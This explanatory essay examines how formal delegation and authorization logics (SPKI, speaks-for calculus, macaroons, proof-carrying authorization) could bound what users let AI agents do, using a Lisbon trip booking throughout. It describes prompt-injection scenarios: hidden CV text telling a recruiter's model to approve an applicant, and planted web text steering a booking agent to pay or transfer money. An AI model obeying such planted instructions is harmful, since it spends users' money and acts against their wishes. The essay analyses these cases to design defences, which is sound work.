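# Can formal delegation logics express what people intend when they authorize AI agents?

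## What is the difference between authorizing an agent and telling it what you want?

In computer security, authorization means deciding whether a person or program may carry out an action. Since the early 1990s, researchers have built formal logics for this, in which one party can pass some of its permissions to another and a computer can check by proof that a request stays within them. Applying these logics to software agents that run on large language models is new and awkward, because people rarely give such an agent a list of permitted actions. Instead, they tell it what they want done in a sentence or two and leave out most of the details.

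Suppose a user types: "Book me a trip to the Lisbon conference for under €1,200, somewhere decent to stay." This gives the agent a goal, but does not by itself authorize it to charge a card or send a passport number to an airline. Authority is what the agent is permitted to do, as opposed to what it is able to do or has been asked to do. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) separates the two, and says that whoever delegates must provide both an objective and the legitimate authority to pursue it. How well a model reasons does not determine how much authority it has, so even a weak model can hold far too much. In security, delegation means passing on authority, while passing on a goal is called goal delegation. Problems arise when a system treats a goal as granting authority, or authority as specifying a goal.

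### How a request becomes an action

A language model only produces text. To let it act, a developer gives it a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a format for its arguments. The model can then output a tool call, a structured request to run one of them. In an example from OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, a user asks about the weather in Paris, and the model outputs a call to a tool named get_weather, with Paris as the location. The developer's code looks up the temperature and sends it back, and the model writes the answer. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the same loop and stresses that the model "never runs anything on its own". Other code runs each operation, and the loop repeats until the model stops outputting calls.

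A tool call can be very small. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project behind a common standard for connecting models to tools, gives an example in its July release notes that contains only a tool name, "search", one argument, "otters", and some software version information. It doesn't include the reason for the search.

The Lisbon trip might take dozens of these calls to search for flights, read the conference website, compare hotels, book and pay. An operator is a kind of action, such as "book a hotel", and an operation is that action with its arguments filled in, such as "book this hotel from 12 to 15 May for €420". The user wrote none of those arguments and may never see them. The draft tools specification of the Model Context Protocol describes tools as "model-controlled" because the model can find and invoke them based on how it interprets the prompt. It recommends that a human always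 be able to refuse a call.

### Who checks the call

Other code carries out the model's call, so a check can happen between the model's output and its effect. Authentication establishes who sent the request. Authorization is a further check. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, note that an agent can hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a specific request. They add that one call may involve four different parties: the user who asked for the task, the agent that chose the action, the software that holds the credentials, and the service that receives the request. A principal is any person, program or key whose statements count when a system decides on access. A credential is a signed statement that grants authority or states a fact used in granting it, and its scope is the set of actions, resources and limits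 that the grant covers.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out two design rules that govern the check. As the lecture slides *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems* summarize them, complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, and least privilege requires a program to work with the smallest set of powers that gets the job done. The component that does the checking is called a reference monitor, an idea security engineers usually trace to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972). It has to sit outside the program it constrains, check every access attempt, resist tampering, and be small enough for people to verify. For an AI agent, the monitor is software that inspects each tool call before it runs and that the model cannot bypass, whatever text it produces.

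Complete mediation carries over to agents fairly easily, at least in theory, but least privilege does not. Before the agent has searched, nobody knows which airline or hotel it will need to pay, so the grant must either be broad or wait until after the search. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked industry how to set least privilege when an agent's required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed", and how an agent might convey the intent of its actions.

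In practice, authorization is usually broad. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, give the example of an organization that lets its agent read and export records because some jobs need exports. A user asks the agent for a summary of recent records. If the agent proposes a bulk export, a check on the credential alone will allow it because the organization authorized exports, even though this user asked only for a summary.

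### The confused deputy

Programs went wrong in this way long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a story from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls the story nearly true.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, in a directory called SYSX. A customer who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics on how people used the programming language in a file called STAT in the same directory, so the staff gave it a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX. The company's billing records were also in SYSX, in a file called BILL. A customer who had learned that name gave it as the file for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had the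 license, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy then considers the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but customers had good reason to send output elsewhere. It could refuse names in SYSX, but that directory did not exist under that name when the programmers wrote the code, and someone with legitimate access to it might want output there. It could refuse BILL, but there were other sensitive files, and the compiler would need an update for each new one. The output code was originally correct and became wrong, without any change to it, when the staff granted the license.

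He says the problem was that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the customer who invoked it and the license from the company, and could not keep them apart. It needed the license to write the statistics and the customer's authority to write the debugging output. "The compiler had no way of expressing these intents!" he writes. Tymshare added a system call that let a program switch between its two authorities. Some applications soon needed more than two, and the system had other kinds of authority besides access to files.

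Hardy came to favour solving this with capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that both name a resource and permit stated actions on it. The company would give the compiler a capability for STAT, and the customer would supply one for the output file. A customer with no right to write to BILL would have no capability to supply for it. The compiler would use the capability meant for each task, so a customer could not use the company's permission by supplying only a file name. Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016) proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capability systems and permission lists are fundamentally different. Much agent software still separates naming from permission. In the Model Context Protocol draft, a handle is an identifier that an agent passes back to continue working with something such as a shopping basket. The draft describes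 the handle as "a name, not a capability" on servers that authenticate their callers, and recommends that these servers check the caller's authorization every time.

Language model agents are subject to a worse form of the confused deputy problem. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in content that an agent reads, and the agent follows them. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview. Database software can keep commands and data apart because it processes them differently, but a language model only predicts what comes next in a single run of text. David C therefore argues that Hardy's problem can be fixed but the language model's version may never be fixed completely,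 and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". This argument is based on how the models work and is not a proof, but the post's design advice holds either way, which is to use safeguards that are not themselves language models to limit what the system can do.

Capabilities partly help here. Suppose the Lisbon agent holds a capability to charge the user's card up to €1,200 for travel. Planted text on a hotel review page recommends booking through a certain website, and the agent pays that website €900 for a room nobody would want. The agent used the right capability for the job, and the charge was within its scope. Hardy's "intents" were about which authority goes with which act. A capability can express that, but not whether the user would have wanted this particular payment.

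### Four things people call intent

In discussions of agents, "intent" has at least four meanings. It can mean what the user has in mind, what the user said or wrote (expressed intent), what a person or program takes the user to have meant (inferred intent), or the machine-checkable record that a reference monitor enforces (encoded intent).

Zhu and Wang give a working version of this distinction. They deliberately leave the user's "unobservable mental state" out of their definitions and start from the text of the request in a trusted message. A classifier interprets the request, and the system removes anything the organization's standing policy forbids. They call what remains "authorized intent" and record it in a short-lived certificate, their form of encoded intent. The certificate lists the kinds of action allowed and denied, limits on resources and effects, a confidence score and an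 expiry time. It can narrow the standing policy but never widen it, so a bad interpretation cannot give the agent powers that the organization withheld, though it can still allow things the user never asked for. Purpose, the end that an action is meant to serve, is a separate concept.

Inference can recover some of what is lost between what a user has in mind and what is recorded. The Lisbon user gave no travel dates, but any competent assistant would infer that the stay should cover the conference. That inferred intent is closer to what the user has in mind than the words were. However, the dates are on the conference website, and Zhu and Wang class web content as untrusted. It may inform the agent's planning, but it may not silently become part of what authorizes an action. This is a sensible defence against prompt injection, but it means that the user's message alone cannot supply the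 dates, one of the most obvious limits on this trip.

### What the Lisbon request contains

The user specifies only the €1,200 limit exactly. "Decent" is vague, since it has no agreed threshold and the user may not have one in mind until they see the hotel. The user also leaves a good deal unstated, including that the dates should match the conference and that the agent should not send the passport to anyone who doesn't need it. They would probably be surprised to have to mention either.

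An encoding of all this can fail in two ways. It can permit something the user would refuse (over-permission), or it can refuse something the user wanted (over-refusal). If *W* is the set of complete bookings the user would accept and *E* the set that the encoding permits, over-permission is whatever lies in *E* but outside *W*, and over-refusal is whatever lies in *W* but outside *E*. The sets have to contain complete bookings, because a spending limit applies to the total and no single payment shows whether the agent has kept to it. Plausible rules for the Lisbon trip go wrong in both directions:

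| Part of the request | A rule someone might write | What it wrongly permits | What it wrongly refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under €1,200 (exact) | No single payment above €600 | Three payments of €500 | A €700 hotel with a €300 flight |
| "Decent" (vague) | Three stars or more | A three-star hotel with months of complaints about damp | A well-kept guesthouse with no star rating |
| Matching dates (unstated) | Arrive the day before the conference opens | Leaving before the last day | A much cheaper flight one day earlier |
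| Passport (unstated) | Send passport details to airlines only | Sending them to an airline that only asked for a name | A hotel that must register foreign guests |

Capping the running total would remove both errors in the €1,200 row, though people might still dispute whether the conference fee counts. No similar rewrite works for "decent", where moving the threshold mostly replaces one error with the other.

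Formal guarantees tend to cover only over-permission. Zhu and Wang prove that their system confines an agent to the expressed request if, among other conditions, everything the certificate allows falls within a reference description of that request. A certificate that allowed nothing would meet this condition. They therefore measure needless refusals separately and describe the ideal policy as the one that exposes the fewest effects while staying above a minimum level of usefulness. Someone must also write the reference description before the guarantee can apply. In their tests, Zhu and Wang wrote it themselves, for invented tasks.

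Those tests suggest where encodings go wrong. Three open-weight models identified the kind of action a request called for in 73% to 85% of 55 tasks, but got the exact limits on resources right in only 18% to 58%. In 198 trials with hostile or ambiguous tasks, the full system accepted 40 drafts that went beyond the request, though it held them for review and none took effect. In 24 of the 40, the agent had inflated an amount and the certificate's limits were missing or too weak to catch it. When Zhu and Wang rescored the same trials under stricter limits, the number of bad drafts accepted fell from 40 to none, but the number of useful drafts accepted, from 108 trials with harmless requests, also fell from 36 to 15. The models were well behind the best of late 2026, so current systems probably make fewer errors. The tradeoff between accepting bad drafts and rejecting good ones depends less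 on the models, because a strict check must reject both when it finds no clear limit in the record.

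## How do delegation certificates pass authority from one party to another?

An agent planning the Lisbon trip may hand the hotel search to a second agent that only books rooms. The booking service then receives a request from a program the user has never heard of, and must determine whether that program is acting with the user's authority. Around 1990, researchers at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation faced the same question with workstations and file servers instead of agents. Abadi, Burrows and colleagues (1993) expressed it in formal logic in *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems*. One of them, Butler Lampson, later helped design SPKI, a certificate format that uses much of their approach.

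### Says, controls and speaks for

The logic starts with three expressions. "*A* says *s*" means that principal *A* has made the statement *s*, which may be a fact ("this key belongs to Bob") or a request ("delete this file"). "*A* controls *s*" means that if *A* says *s*, then *s* holds. When *s* is a request, "*A* controls *s*" amounts to putting *A* on an access control list, which names the principals a server obeys for that request. "*A* speaks for *B*", written *A* ⇒ *B*, means that the server can treat anything *A* says as if *B* had said it.

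Cryptographic keys count as principals too. The holder of a key pair signs messages with the private half, and anyone can check the signature with the public half. Suppose a booking service's list has the entry "the user controls 'book room 12'", and a request for room 12 arrives with a signature that matches key *K*. If an authority that the service trusts on such matters says that *K* speaks for the user, then the user says "book room 12", and the service books it. Abadi and colleagues treat the request *s* as an uninterpreted symbol when they work out whether to grant access, so its contents play no part in the derivation.

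To delegate, the user would say "the agent speaks for me". The service can act on this only if it has a rule that lets principals appoint others to speak for them. Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992) call this rule the hand-off axiom in a companion paper, *Authentication in Distributed Systems*: if *A* says that *B* speaks for *A*, then *B* does speak for *A*. They reason that without the axiom, *B* could get the same effect by asking *A* to make each statement directly, as long as *A* is competent and reachable. This reasoning suits a user and an agent much less well than a person and their own key, because the user would refuse to say some of what the agent asked them to.

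Neither paper fully endorses the axiom. Abadi and colleagues decline to adopt it in general because *A* might be a group. Every member of a group speaks for it, so any member could use hand-off to add new members. Lampson and colleagues adopt it "for simplicity", but say in a footnote that the general form is too powerful and that it would be better to assume only some instances.

For an agent, even a single instance is too much:

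1. The user says that the agent speaks for the user.
2. By hand-off, the agent speaks for the user.
3. The agent, after reading planted text on a web page, says "transfer €5,000 to this account".
4. Therefore the user says "transfer €5,000 to this account".
5. The user controls transfers from the user's account, so the bank makes the transfer.

Abadi and colleagues accept that "*A* says *B* speaks for *A*" delegates all of *A*'s powers, and they use roles to limit what a principal passes on. A principal *A* can act "as *R*", where *R* is a role such as "normal user" or "traveller", and then has only the powers that servers give to "*A* as *R*". Software that receives only this reduced identity cannot recover the full one on its own. The user could therefore delegate as a traveller and withhold their other powers.

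The name of a role has no meaning of its own. "Traveller" means whatever the airlines, hotels and banks have written next to it on their lists. If every server swapped two role names on all its lists, the effects of the two roles would swap as well. Howell and Kotz (2000), in *A Formal Semantics for SPKI*, point out that to create a new role, a principal has to find every resource the role should reach and add the role to each list. If the principal has no right to edit one of those lists, it cannot express the role it wants, and the Lisbon user has no right to edit any of them.

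The calculus can also distinguish a delegate's requests from those of the party it acts for. "*B* for *A*" is the principal that results when *B* acts on behalf of *A* with *A*'s delegation, and a server can include it separately from *A* in its access control lists. A hotel could let "the agent for the user" make bookings and let only the user cancel them. A weaker form, "*B* quoting *A*", needs no delegation and records only that *B* attributes a request to *A*. Hardy's compiler could have used it to mark the customer's file name as the customer's request, and the operating system could then have refused the write to the billing file. What "*B* for *A*" can do still depends on the lists, and Abadi and colleagues conclude that the meaning of delegation is "a matter of policy or convention".

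### Speaking for someone about some things only

Lampson and colleagues mention in passing that a weaker "speaks for" could cover only certain statements, such as requests to read files. Howell and Kotz turn this into a full logic, in which *B* speaks for *A* regarding a set of statements *T*. If *B* says something in *T*, then *A* says it too, but nothing follows about *A* from *B*'s other statements. If *T* is the set of requests to book a Lisbon hotel for up to €500, the bank example stops at step 4, because the transfer is not in *T*. No server has to change its list, since the delegation itself states the limit.

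Two of their rules explain how chains work. If *B* speaks for *A* regarding *T*, then *B* also speaks for *A* regarding any subset of *T*. And if *C* speaks for *B* regarding some set, and *B* speaks for *A* regarding the same set, then *C* speaks for *A* regarding that set. Suppose *C* speaks for *B* regarding *S*, and *B* speaks for *A* regarding *T*. By the subset rule, both delegations also hold for the overlap *S* ∩ *T*, so *C* speaks for *A* regarding *S* ∩ *T*. Attenuation therefore follows from these two rules. A delegate can write any set into the next delegation, but only the statements that every link allows reach *A* through that chain.

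The set *T* can also limit when the authority applies. If each statement in *T* includes when the operation is to happen, a set that contains only bookings made in April expires automatically at the end of April. A set could also contain only operations on Friday afternoons.

### What an SPKI certificate contains

*SPKI Certificate Theory* (Ellison, Frantz and colleagues, 1999) sets out the design of Simple Public Key Infrastructure (SPKI), which the internet's standards community published as an experimental protocol. The paper traces the word "certificate" to a 1978 bachelor's thesis by Loren Kohnfelder, who used it for a signed record that joins a name to a public key. Such a record helps a server authenticate a keyholder but not decide what the keyholder is authorized to do. An SPKI certificate leaves out the name and attaches the permission directly to the key.

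The main example given for SPKI certificates is a firewall in front of the US Defense Department's machines. With ordinary name certificates, the firewall would need a huge list of people and their permissions, plus further nested lists of who in the Army or the Navy could edit which part. With SPKI, the firewall's list has one entry, which lets the Secretary of Defense's key delegate all access, so the firewall could be a sealed, handheld box. The Secretary issues certificates to subordinates, who issue certificates to theirs, until an enlisted man gets permission to use one protocol but not to pass that permission on.

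Each certificate has five fields:

- The issuer is the key that grants the authority.
- The subject is the key, or the name for a key, that receives it.
- The delegation bit is true if the subject may pass the authority on.
- The authorization, usually called the tag, describes what the subject may do.
- The validity dates are the times between which the grant holds.

A server first checks the signatures and then combines certificates two at a time. Write the two as ⟨*I*₁, *S*₁, *D*₁, *A*₁, *V*₁⟩ and ⟨*I*₂, *S*₂, *D*₂, *A*₂, *V*₂⟩. If *S*₁ is the same key as *I*₂, and *D*₁ is true, they reduce to

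⟨*I*₁, *S*₂, *D*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *V*₁ ∩ *V*₂⟩

as long as neither intersection is empty. The middle party drops out and the authority that is left is what both certificates allow. A chain has to begin with an entry on the server's own list, which has the word "Self" in place of an issuer. Without one, a person could sign a certificate for somebody else's bank account and it would reduce to nothing the bank had agreed to. Howell and Kotz translate the five fields into their logic and show that each reduction of this kind is an application of their overlap theorem, so the procedure never grants more than the logic supports.

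A tag is a nested list of strings, and the server intersects two tags by comparing them element by element. A few special forms stand for more than one string: `(*)` matches anything, `(* set ...)` matches any listed item, `(* prefix ...)` matches strings with a given beginning, and `(* range ...)` matches values between two limits. If one list is longer, the server treats the shorter one as if it were padded with `(*)` elements to the same length, so adding elements to the end of a list can only narrow the permission.

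### The Lisbon trip as a chain

Suppose a booking service lets the user's key make any booking on the user's account. The user authorizes the agent to book flights and hotels in Lisbon for up to €1,200, and the agent authorizes a hotel agent to book hotels for up to €500. In this second grant, the agent mistakenly leaves out the city and sets the end date too late.

| | Issuer | Subject | May delegate | Tag | Valid |
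|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service's own list | Self | User's key | Yes | `(book)` | Always |
| User's certificate | User's key | Agent's key | Yes | `(book (* set flight hotel) lisbon (* range numeric le 1200))` | 1–30 April |
| Agent's certificate | Agent's key | Hotel agent's key | No | `(book hotel (*) (* range numeric le 500))` | 10 April–31 May |
| Result | Self | Hotel agent's key | No | `(book hotel lisbon (* range numeric le 500))` | 10–30 April |

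The service first combines its own entry with the user's certificate. It can do this because the user's key is the subject of the entry and the issuer of the certificate, and the delegation bit is true. The entry's tag, `(book)`, is the shorter list and places no limits on what follows, so the result keeps the user's whole tag. The service then combines this result with the agent's certificate. Intersecting the tags narrows "flight or hotel" to "hotel" and lowers the maximum from 1,200 to 500. "Lisbon" stays because the agent's certificate allows anything in that position. The final result takes the later start date, the earlier end date, and the delegation bit from the last certificate.

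If the hotel agent now signs the request `(book hotel lisbon 420)` on 14 April, the request falls within the resulting authority and the service makes the booking. A request for a room in Porto fails, even though the certificate the agent issued to the hotel agent would have allowed it. The agent's carelessness doesn't harm the user, because the agent had no authority over Porto to delegate.

The dates in the last column limit when the hotel agent may make a booking, not which nights it may book. To limit the nights, the tag would need elements for arrival and departure dates, which the user never stated.

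If the user had written `(book hotel lisbon)`, the tag would have permitted any price, whereas someone who asks a friend to find a hotel in Lisbon without mentioning a price has not agreed to every price. A person who turns a request into a tag therefore has to think of each limit the user would take for granted and write it down.

The subject of a certificate can also be a name. Names come from SDSI, a system by Ron Rivest and Butler Lampson that merged with SPKI. Each key defines its own names, so if George's key defines "fred" and Fred's key defines "sam", then `(name fred sam)` in George's certificates means whoever Fred calls "sam". The user could grant authority to "my agent's hotel booker" without knowing which program that is. The agent would choose the program and could later switch to another.

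### Why the delegation field is a single bit

Ellison and colleagues report that the working group split into three camps over how far an issuer should be able to control further delegation.

One camp wanted no control over delegation. It argued that a ban achieves little, because a subject who may use a permission but not delegate it can still lend out the private key or set up a service that signs whatever a friend sends. It also argued that a ban encourages people to be careless with their keys. Another camp wanted issuers to set a maximum number of further delegation steps, such as two. This was the original design, but it was rejected because nobody could predict the right number. A subject might always need one more step, for example to create a temporary key for a laptop. A depth limit also does little to control how widely a permission spreads, since each holder can delegate to any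 number of others.

The designers chose the yes/no bit because some issuers have a reason to forbid delegation. For example, the US Commerce Department might certify manufacturers to declare encryption software exportable and would want a direct legal agreement with each one. Subjects could get around a ban on delegation by lending their private keys, but the paper argues that people will value their keys too much to lend them, and that hardware can make a key impossible to copy. It acknowledges that this does not stop a subject from running a service that signs for others, though a lack of network connection might.

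Howell and Kotz agree with the first camp. They add that people who evade the bit also destroy the audit trail, because the server receives only the lender's key and has no record of who was behind the request. Their case looks stronger for agents than it did for people in 2000, because an agent is online nearly all the time and routinely acts on requests from other programs. If the hotel agent in the example lets a third agent choose the room and then signs the booking itself, it passes on no certificate, so the bit has no effect.

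SPKI's names offer another way around the delegation bit. If the user issues a certificate to "my agent's hotel booker" with the bit set to false, the agent can still attach that name to any key, or to several at once. Ellison and colleagues acknowledge this and consider it useful, since it lets a person move authority from a well-protected key to one for everyday use.

### Three bookings at €500

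The hotel agent's final tag permits any Lisbon hotel booking of up to €500. Suppose the agent books a room for €500, doesn't receive the confirmation, and then books €500 rooms at two other hotels. Each request falls within the tag, so the service accepts all three, and the agent spends €1,500 when its budget was €1,200.

A lower cap would only slow this down. A tag describes a set of single requests, and the check tests whether the current request belongs to that set. If the set contains a booking at some price *p* above zero, the subject can make that booking *n* times at a total cost of *np*, which exceeds any budget when *n* is large enough. A certificate keeps no running total because none of its five fields records what the subject has already done.

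Splitting the work between agents makes the problem worse. The agent could give a flight agent a cap of €1,200 and the hotel agent a cap of €500. Both certificates are properly attenuated because neither exceeds the agent's own authority, but the two delegates can spend €1,700 with one booking each. Attenuation limits each request a delegate makes, but not the total.

An SPKI certificate can require a "one-time revalidation", in which an online service must confirm the certificate each time somebody uses it. The service could confirm it once and then refuse, which would limit the hotel agent to a single booking. But the service would store the count outside the certificate, as reference monitors do when they keep totals.

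### Who decides what a tag means

Ellison and colleagues say that the application that uses a tag will probably define it, and that the tag's strings have meaning to that application. The reduction procedure does not depend on those meanings, so replacing "book" with "blick" and "hotel" with "zorp" in every row of the table would not change how the chain reduces.

The booking service's code therefore determines what the tag means, including whether 500 is a price in euros or dollars, whether it covers a night or the whole stay, and whether it includes the city's tourist tax. Another service might put the number of guests in the fourth position, and the same tag would then permit a booking for 500 people at any price. If a service spells the city "lisboa", the strings do not match and the hotel agent cannot book anything through that service. The logic is sound in all of these cases because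 it guarantees only that the final tag lies within the user's tag, not that the service interprets that tag as the user meant it.

How permissions combine can depend on the program that checks them. Ellison and colleagues show how SPKI could express the certificates that websites use for secure connections. A browser would check separately for permission to make secure connections and permission to use a particular domain name. They note that the requirement to have both is in the browser's code, not in the certificate.

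A user can include a word like "decent" in a certificate only if the service has defined an element for it. Even if a service accepted `(book hotel lisbon decent)`, the user would sign the certificate, but the service, which profits from the booking, would decide which hotels counted as decent.

The user also cannot write "any hotel except the ones by the airport", because SPKI's special forms cover sets, prefixes and ranges but not exceptions. Howell and Kotz advise strongly against filling this gap by letting tags contain negated statements. In their logic, a delegate who speaks for *A* regarding a statement also speaks for *A* regarding its negation. If principals could make negative statements, the delegate could say both, and *A* would have said a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a narrow grant would become unlimited. SPKI avoids this because its tags cannot express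 both a statement and its negation.

Tags also have technical limits. In *Understanding SPKI/SDSI Using First-Order Logic*, Li and Mitchell consider an issuer who grants the same key the range 1 to 5 in one certificate and 4 to 10 in another. Together these cover 2 to 7, but the reduction rule cannot derive that range because it cannot merge two grants, so Li and Mitchell call the procedure incomplete. Howell and Kotz would disagree that anything is missing, since in the main version of their logic two separate delegations do not add up to one that covers both sets. The dispute matters little for the hotel agent, because it asks for one price at a time and any single price from 2 to 7 falls within at least one of the certificates.

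Li and Mitchell also repeat Howell's earlier finding that sometimes no finite collection of tags can describe the overlap of two tags. *A Note On SPKI's Authorisation Syntax* offers a workaround, a restricted form of tag that seems to cover what people use in practice and lets a server reach a decision in nearly linear time.

### What other languages let a delegator say

Some of what SPKI leaves out is easy to add. *Delegation Logic* (Li, Grosof and Feigenbaum, 2003) starts with the example of a bookstore that wants to give a 15% discount to students at a nearby university. If certificates can carry only permissions, as in the first version of SPKI, the store has to delegate the discount to the university, and the university has to issue each student a separate certificate for every shop with an offer. It would be simpler for the university to certify once that someone is a student and for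 each shop to decide what students get. The names that SPKI adopted from SDSI partly allow this, since a university can define a name that covers all its students.

Delegation Logic goes further by letting statements include specific details and refer to one another. A hospital can give each patient's physician access to that patient's records. A bank can require any two cashiers to approve a transaction and rely on other credentials to establish who is a cashier, whereas SPKI can only require some number of signatures from a fixed list. Delegation Logic also lets an issuer set a delegation depth, the option SPKI's designers rejected. For the Lisbon trip, the user could allow the agent to send passport details to a hotel only if the user has a booking there. This is much closer to what the user would want than a rule covering all hotels, though it still assumes that the hotel needs the passport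 details.

SecPAL, a policy language from Microsoft Research, has similar aims and a syntax close to English. It uses the phrase "can say" to delegate authority. A user might state that the tourist board can say which hotels are licensed, and that the agent can book a hotel if it is licensed and costs less than €500. The user can forbid the tourist board to pass this role on, or allow a fixed number of further steps. Such a policy is much easier to read than a nested list, which matters if the user is supposed to check it.

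Macaroons and Biscuit are newer token formats. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, describe them as a natural fit for delegation chains because any holder can add a condition, called a caveat, but no holder can widen the token's authority. In a macaroon, the issuing service uses a secret key to compute a code over the token's contents. To add a caveat such as "hotels only", a holder computes a new code from the old code and the caveat, then passes on the token with only the new code. The recipient cannot recover the old code from the new one and so cannot remove the caveat. The holder does not need a key pair or any contact with the issuer. Biscuit works similarly but uses public-key signatures, and its conditions are small logic programs.

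A caveat can be any condition the service can evaluate when a request arrives, including one that requires another party's approval. SPKI's fixed forms for sets, prefixes and ranges are much narrower. A user could even write "total spending under €1,200" as a caveat, but the token would not store the running total, so the service would have to keep it to evaluate the caveat.

Current agent software often uses none of these mechanisms. Dantuluri and Sundi, who work for VotalAI, which sells access controls for agents and so has an interest in finding gaps, found that three widely used agent frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, do not narrow authority by default when one agent delegates to another. The Model Context Protocol's authorization rules limit a token to a particular server but do not narrow it at each step either. Dantuluri and Sundi then built a broker, a reference monitor that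 also issues a narrower token at each delegation. In 2,000 simulated cases, a hijacked sub-agent with an ordinary shared credential could carry out all 8,100 actions in the test environment. With the broker, it could carry out only the actions in its own sub-task, 1.5 on average. This result follows almost directly from the design, because the broker refuses any action the token does not list, and each sub-task in the simulation already had a correct list.

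## What does a proof of authorization prove?

An SPKI server can decide every request itself because SPKI certificates express so little. It intersects tags and dates, a procedure that always ends. Policies with general rules are harder, since a server might search for a long time without determining whether a request follows from them. *Proof-carrying authentication* (Appel and Felten, 1999) leaves the search to the client, which must send a proof that the policy permits its request. The server only checks the proof. Later work mostly calls this proof-carrying authorization, because signatures already establish who made each statement and the proof concerns what follows from those statements.

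### Finding a proof and checking one

An exchange runs like this:

1. The client asks for something, such as opening a door.
2. The server replies with a statement that the client has to prove. The statement includes a nonce, a number the server has never used before, so nobody can reuse an old proof.
3. The client collects signed credentials and looks for a chain of inferences that leads from them, and from the server's policy, to the statement.
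4. The client sends the proof and the credentials.
5. The server checks the signatures, then checks that every line of the proof is either a premise it accepts or follows from earlier lines by a rule of the logic. If everything passes, it carries out the request.

In 2007, Bowers, Bauer and colleagues described a system of this kind that they were installing on two floors of a building at Carnegie Mellon University (*Consumable Credentials in Logic-Based Access-Control Systems*). When a phone requested entry, a small computer at the door replied over Bluetooth with the statement to prove. The phone built the proof, sometimes with credentials from other people's phones, and sent it back. Bauer, Schneider and Felten had already used the same approach to control access to web pages (*A General and Flexible Access-Control System for the Web*).

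Appel and Felten's logic is higher-order, which means that its rules can quantify over statements as well as over people and files. "*B* speaks for *A*" can then be defined within the logic as shorthand for "for every statement *s*, if *B* says *s*, then *A* says *s*". This let them build SPKI, the X.509 certificates that websites use, and other schemes inside one system. But the logic has no decision procedure, meaning that no program can determine for every policy and request whether a proof exists. A server that had to find the proofs itself could not rely on such a logic. Checking a finished proof is easy, because the checker only compares each line with the rule that line cites.

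The server also doesn't have to trust whatever found the proof. The client could run a search program or ask a language model to guess, and a wrong proof would fail the check. The risk is to the honest client, which may hold the right credentials but fail to find the proof. In *Non-Interference in Constructive Authorization Logic* (2006), Garg and Pfenning wrote that this had not been a problem in practice, because the search programs seemed fast enough.

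### One hotel booking, line by line

Suppose the user has authorized the agent to book a Lisbon hotel for up to €500, and the agent has picked Hotel X. Let *b* stand for "book Hotel X from 12 to 15 May for €420", together with the nonce. The booking service asks the agent to prove "the service says *b*". The proof needs these premises:

| Premise | Content | Kind | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|---|
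| Service's rule | The service says: if the user says to make a booking on the user's account, make it | Policy | The service |
| User's grant | The user says: if the agent says to book a hotel, the hotel is in Lisbon, the price is at most €500 and today is in April, book it | Signed | The user |
| Location rule | The user says: if the tourist board says a hotel is in Lisbon, it is in Lisbon | Signed | The user |
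| Request | The agent says *b* | Signed | The agent |
| Location | The tourist board says Hotel X is in Lisbon | Signed statement of a fact about the world | The tourist board |
| Date | Today is 14 April | Fact about the world | The service's clock |
| Keys | The three signing keys belong to the user, the agent and the tourist board | Fact about the world | The service's account records |

Proofs in Garg and Pfenning's logic rely mainly on two rules. The first is that every principal says whatever is true, so "*A* says *s*" follows from *s*. The reverse does not hold, or anyone could gain access by asserting that they had it. The second is that principals accept the consequences of their own statements, so if *A* says "if *s*, then *t*" and *A* says *s*, then *A* says *t*.

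1. The tourist board says Hotel X is in Lisbon. (Location, keys)
2. The user says that the tourist board says so. (Line 1, which is true, so everyone says it)
3. The user says Hotel X is in Lisbon. (Line 2, location rule)
4. The user says that the agent says *b*. (Request, keys)
5. The user says that today is in April and that 420 is at most 500. (Date, arithmetic)
6. The user says *b*. (Lines 3 to 5, user's grant)
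7. The service says that the user says *b*. (Line 6)
8. The service says *b*. (Line 7, service's rule)

According to line 6, the user says to book Hotel X, although the user has never heard of it. Garg and Pfenning reject reading "says" as "believes" or "knows", since everyone in the logic says every truth, including truths they are unaware of. "Is committed to" is a closer reading. The commitment here comes from the grant, and whoever turned the user's typed message into that grant chose its limits of €500 and April, which were not in the message.

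Facts about the world enter the proof through a person's statement or a device's reading. If the tourist board lists a hotel 40 kilometres from Lisbon as being in the city, the proof is still valid, even though the user ends up staying far away. Nobody needs to sign a statement of facts that the service can look up, such as the date. Garg and Pfenning's *Stateful Authorization Logic* presents a logic with built-in support for outside procedures that check the state of the system.

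### Credentials that work once

Nothing in this proof stops the agent from proving a second booking the next day. In ordinary logic, using a premise does not use it up. In linear logic, which the logician Jean-Yves Girard introduced in 1987, it does. Garg, Bauer and colleagues, in *A Linear Logic of Authorization and Knowledge*, applied this to authorization in 2006. Their example is a personal cheque for $10, a signed statement that the recipient can cash only once. They keep premises in two groups, Γ and Δ, and write

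Γ; Δ ⟹ *F*

to mean that one can obtain *F* by using everything in Δ exactly once and anything in Γ as often as necessary. For the Lisbon booking, the location rule would go in Γ and the user's grant in Δ.

A rule can also replace what it consumes. In Garg and colleagues' model of university course registration, a student holds a certificate for the number of credits they may still take. Registering for a course uses up that certificate and produces another for a smaller number. The same pattern would give the Lisbon trip the running total that an SPKI certificate lacks:

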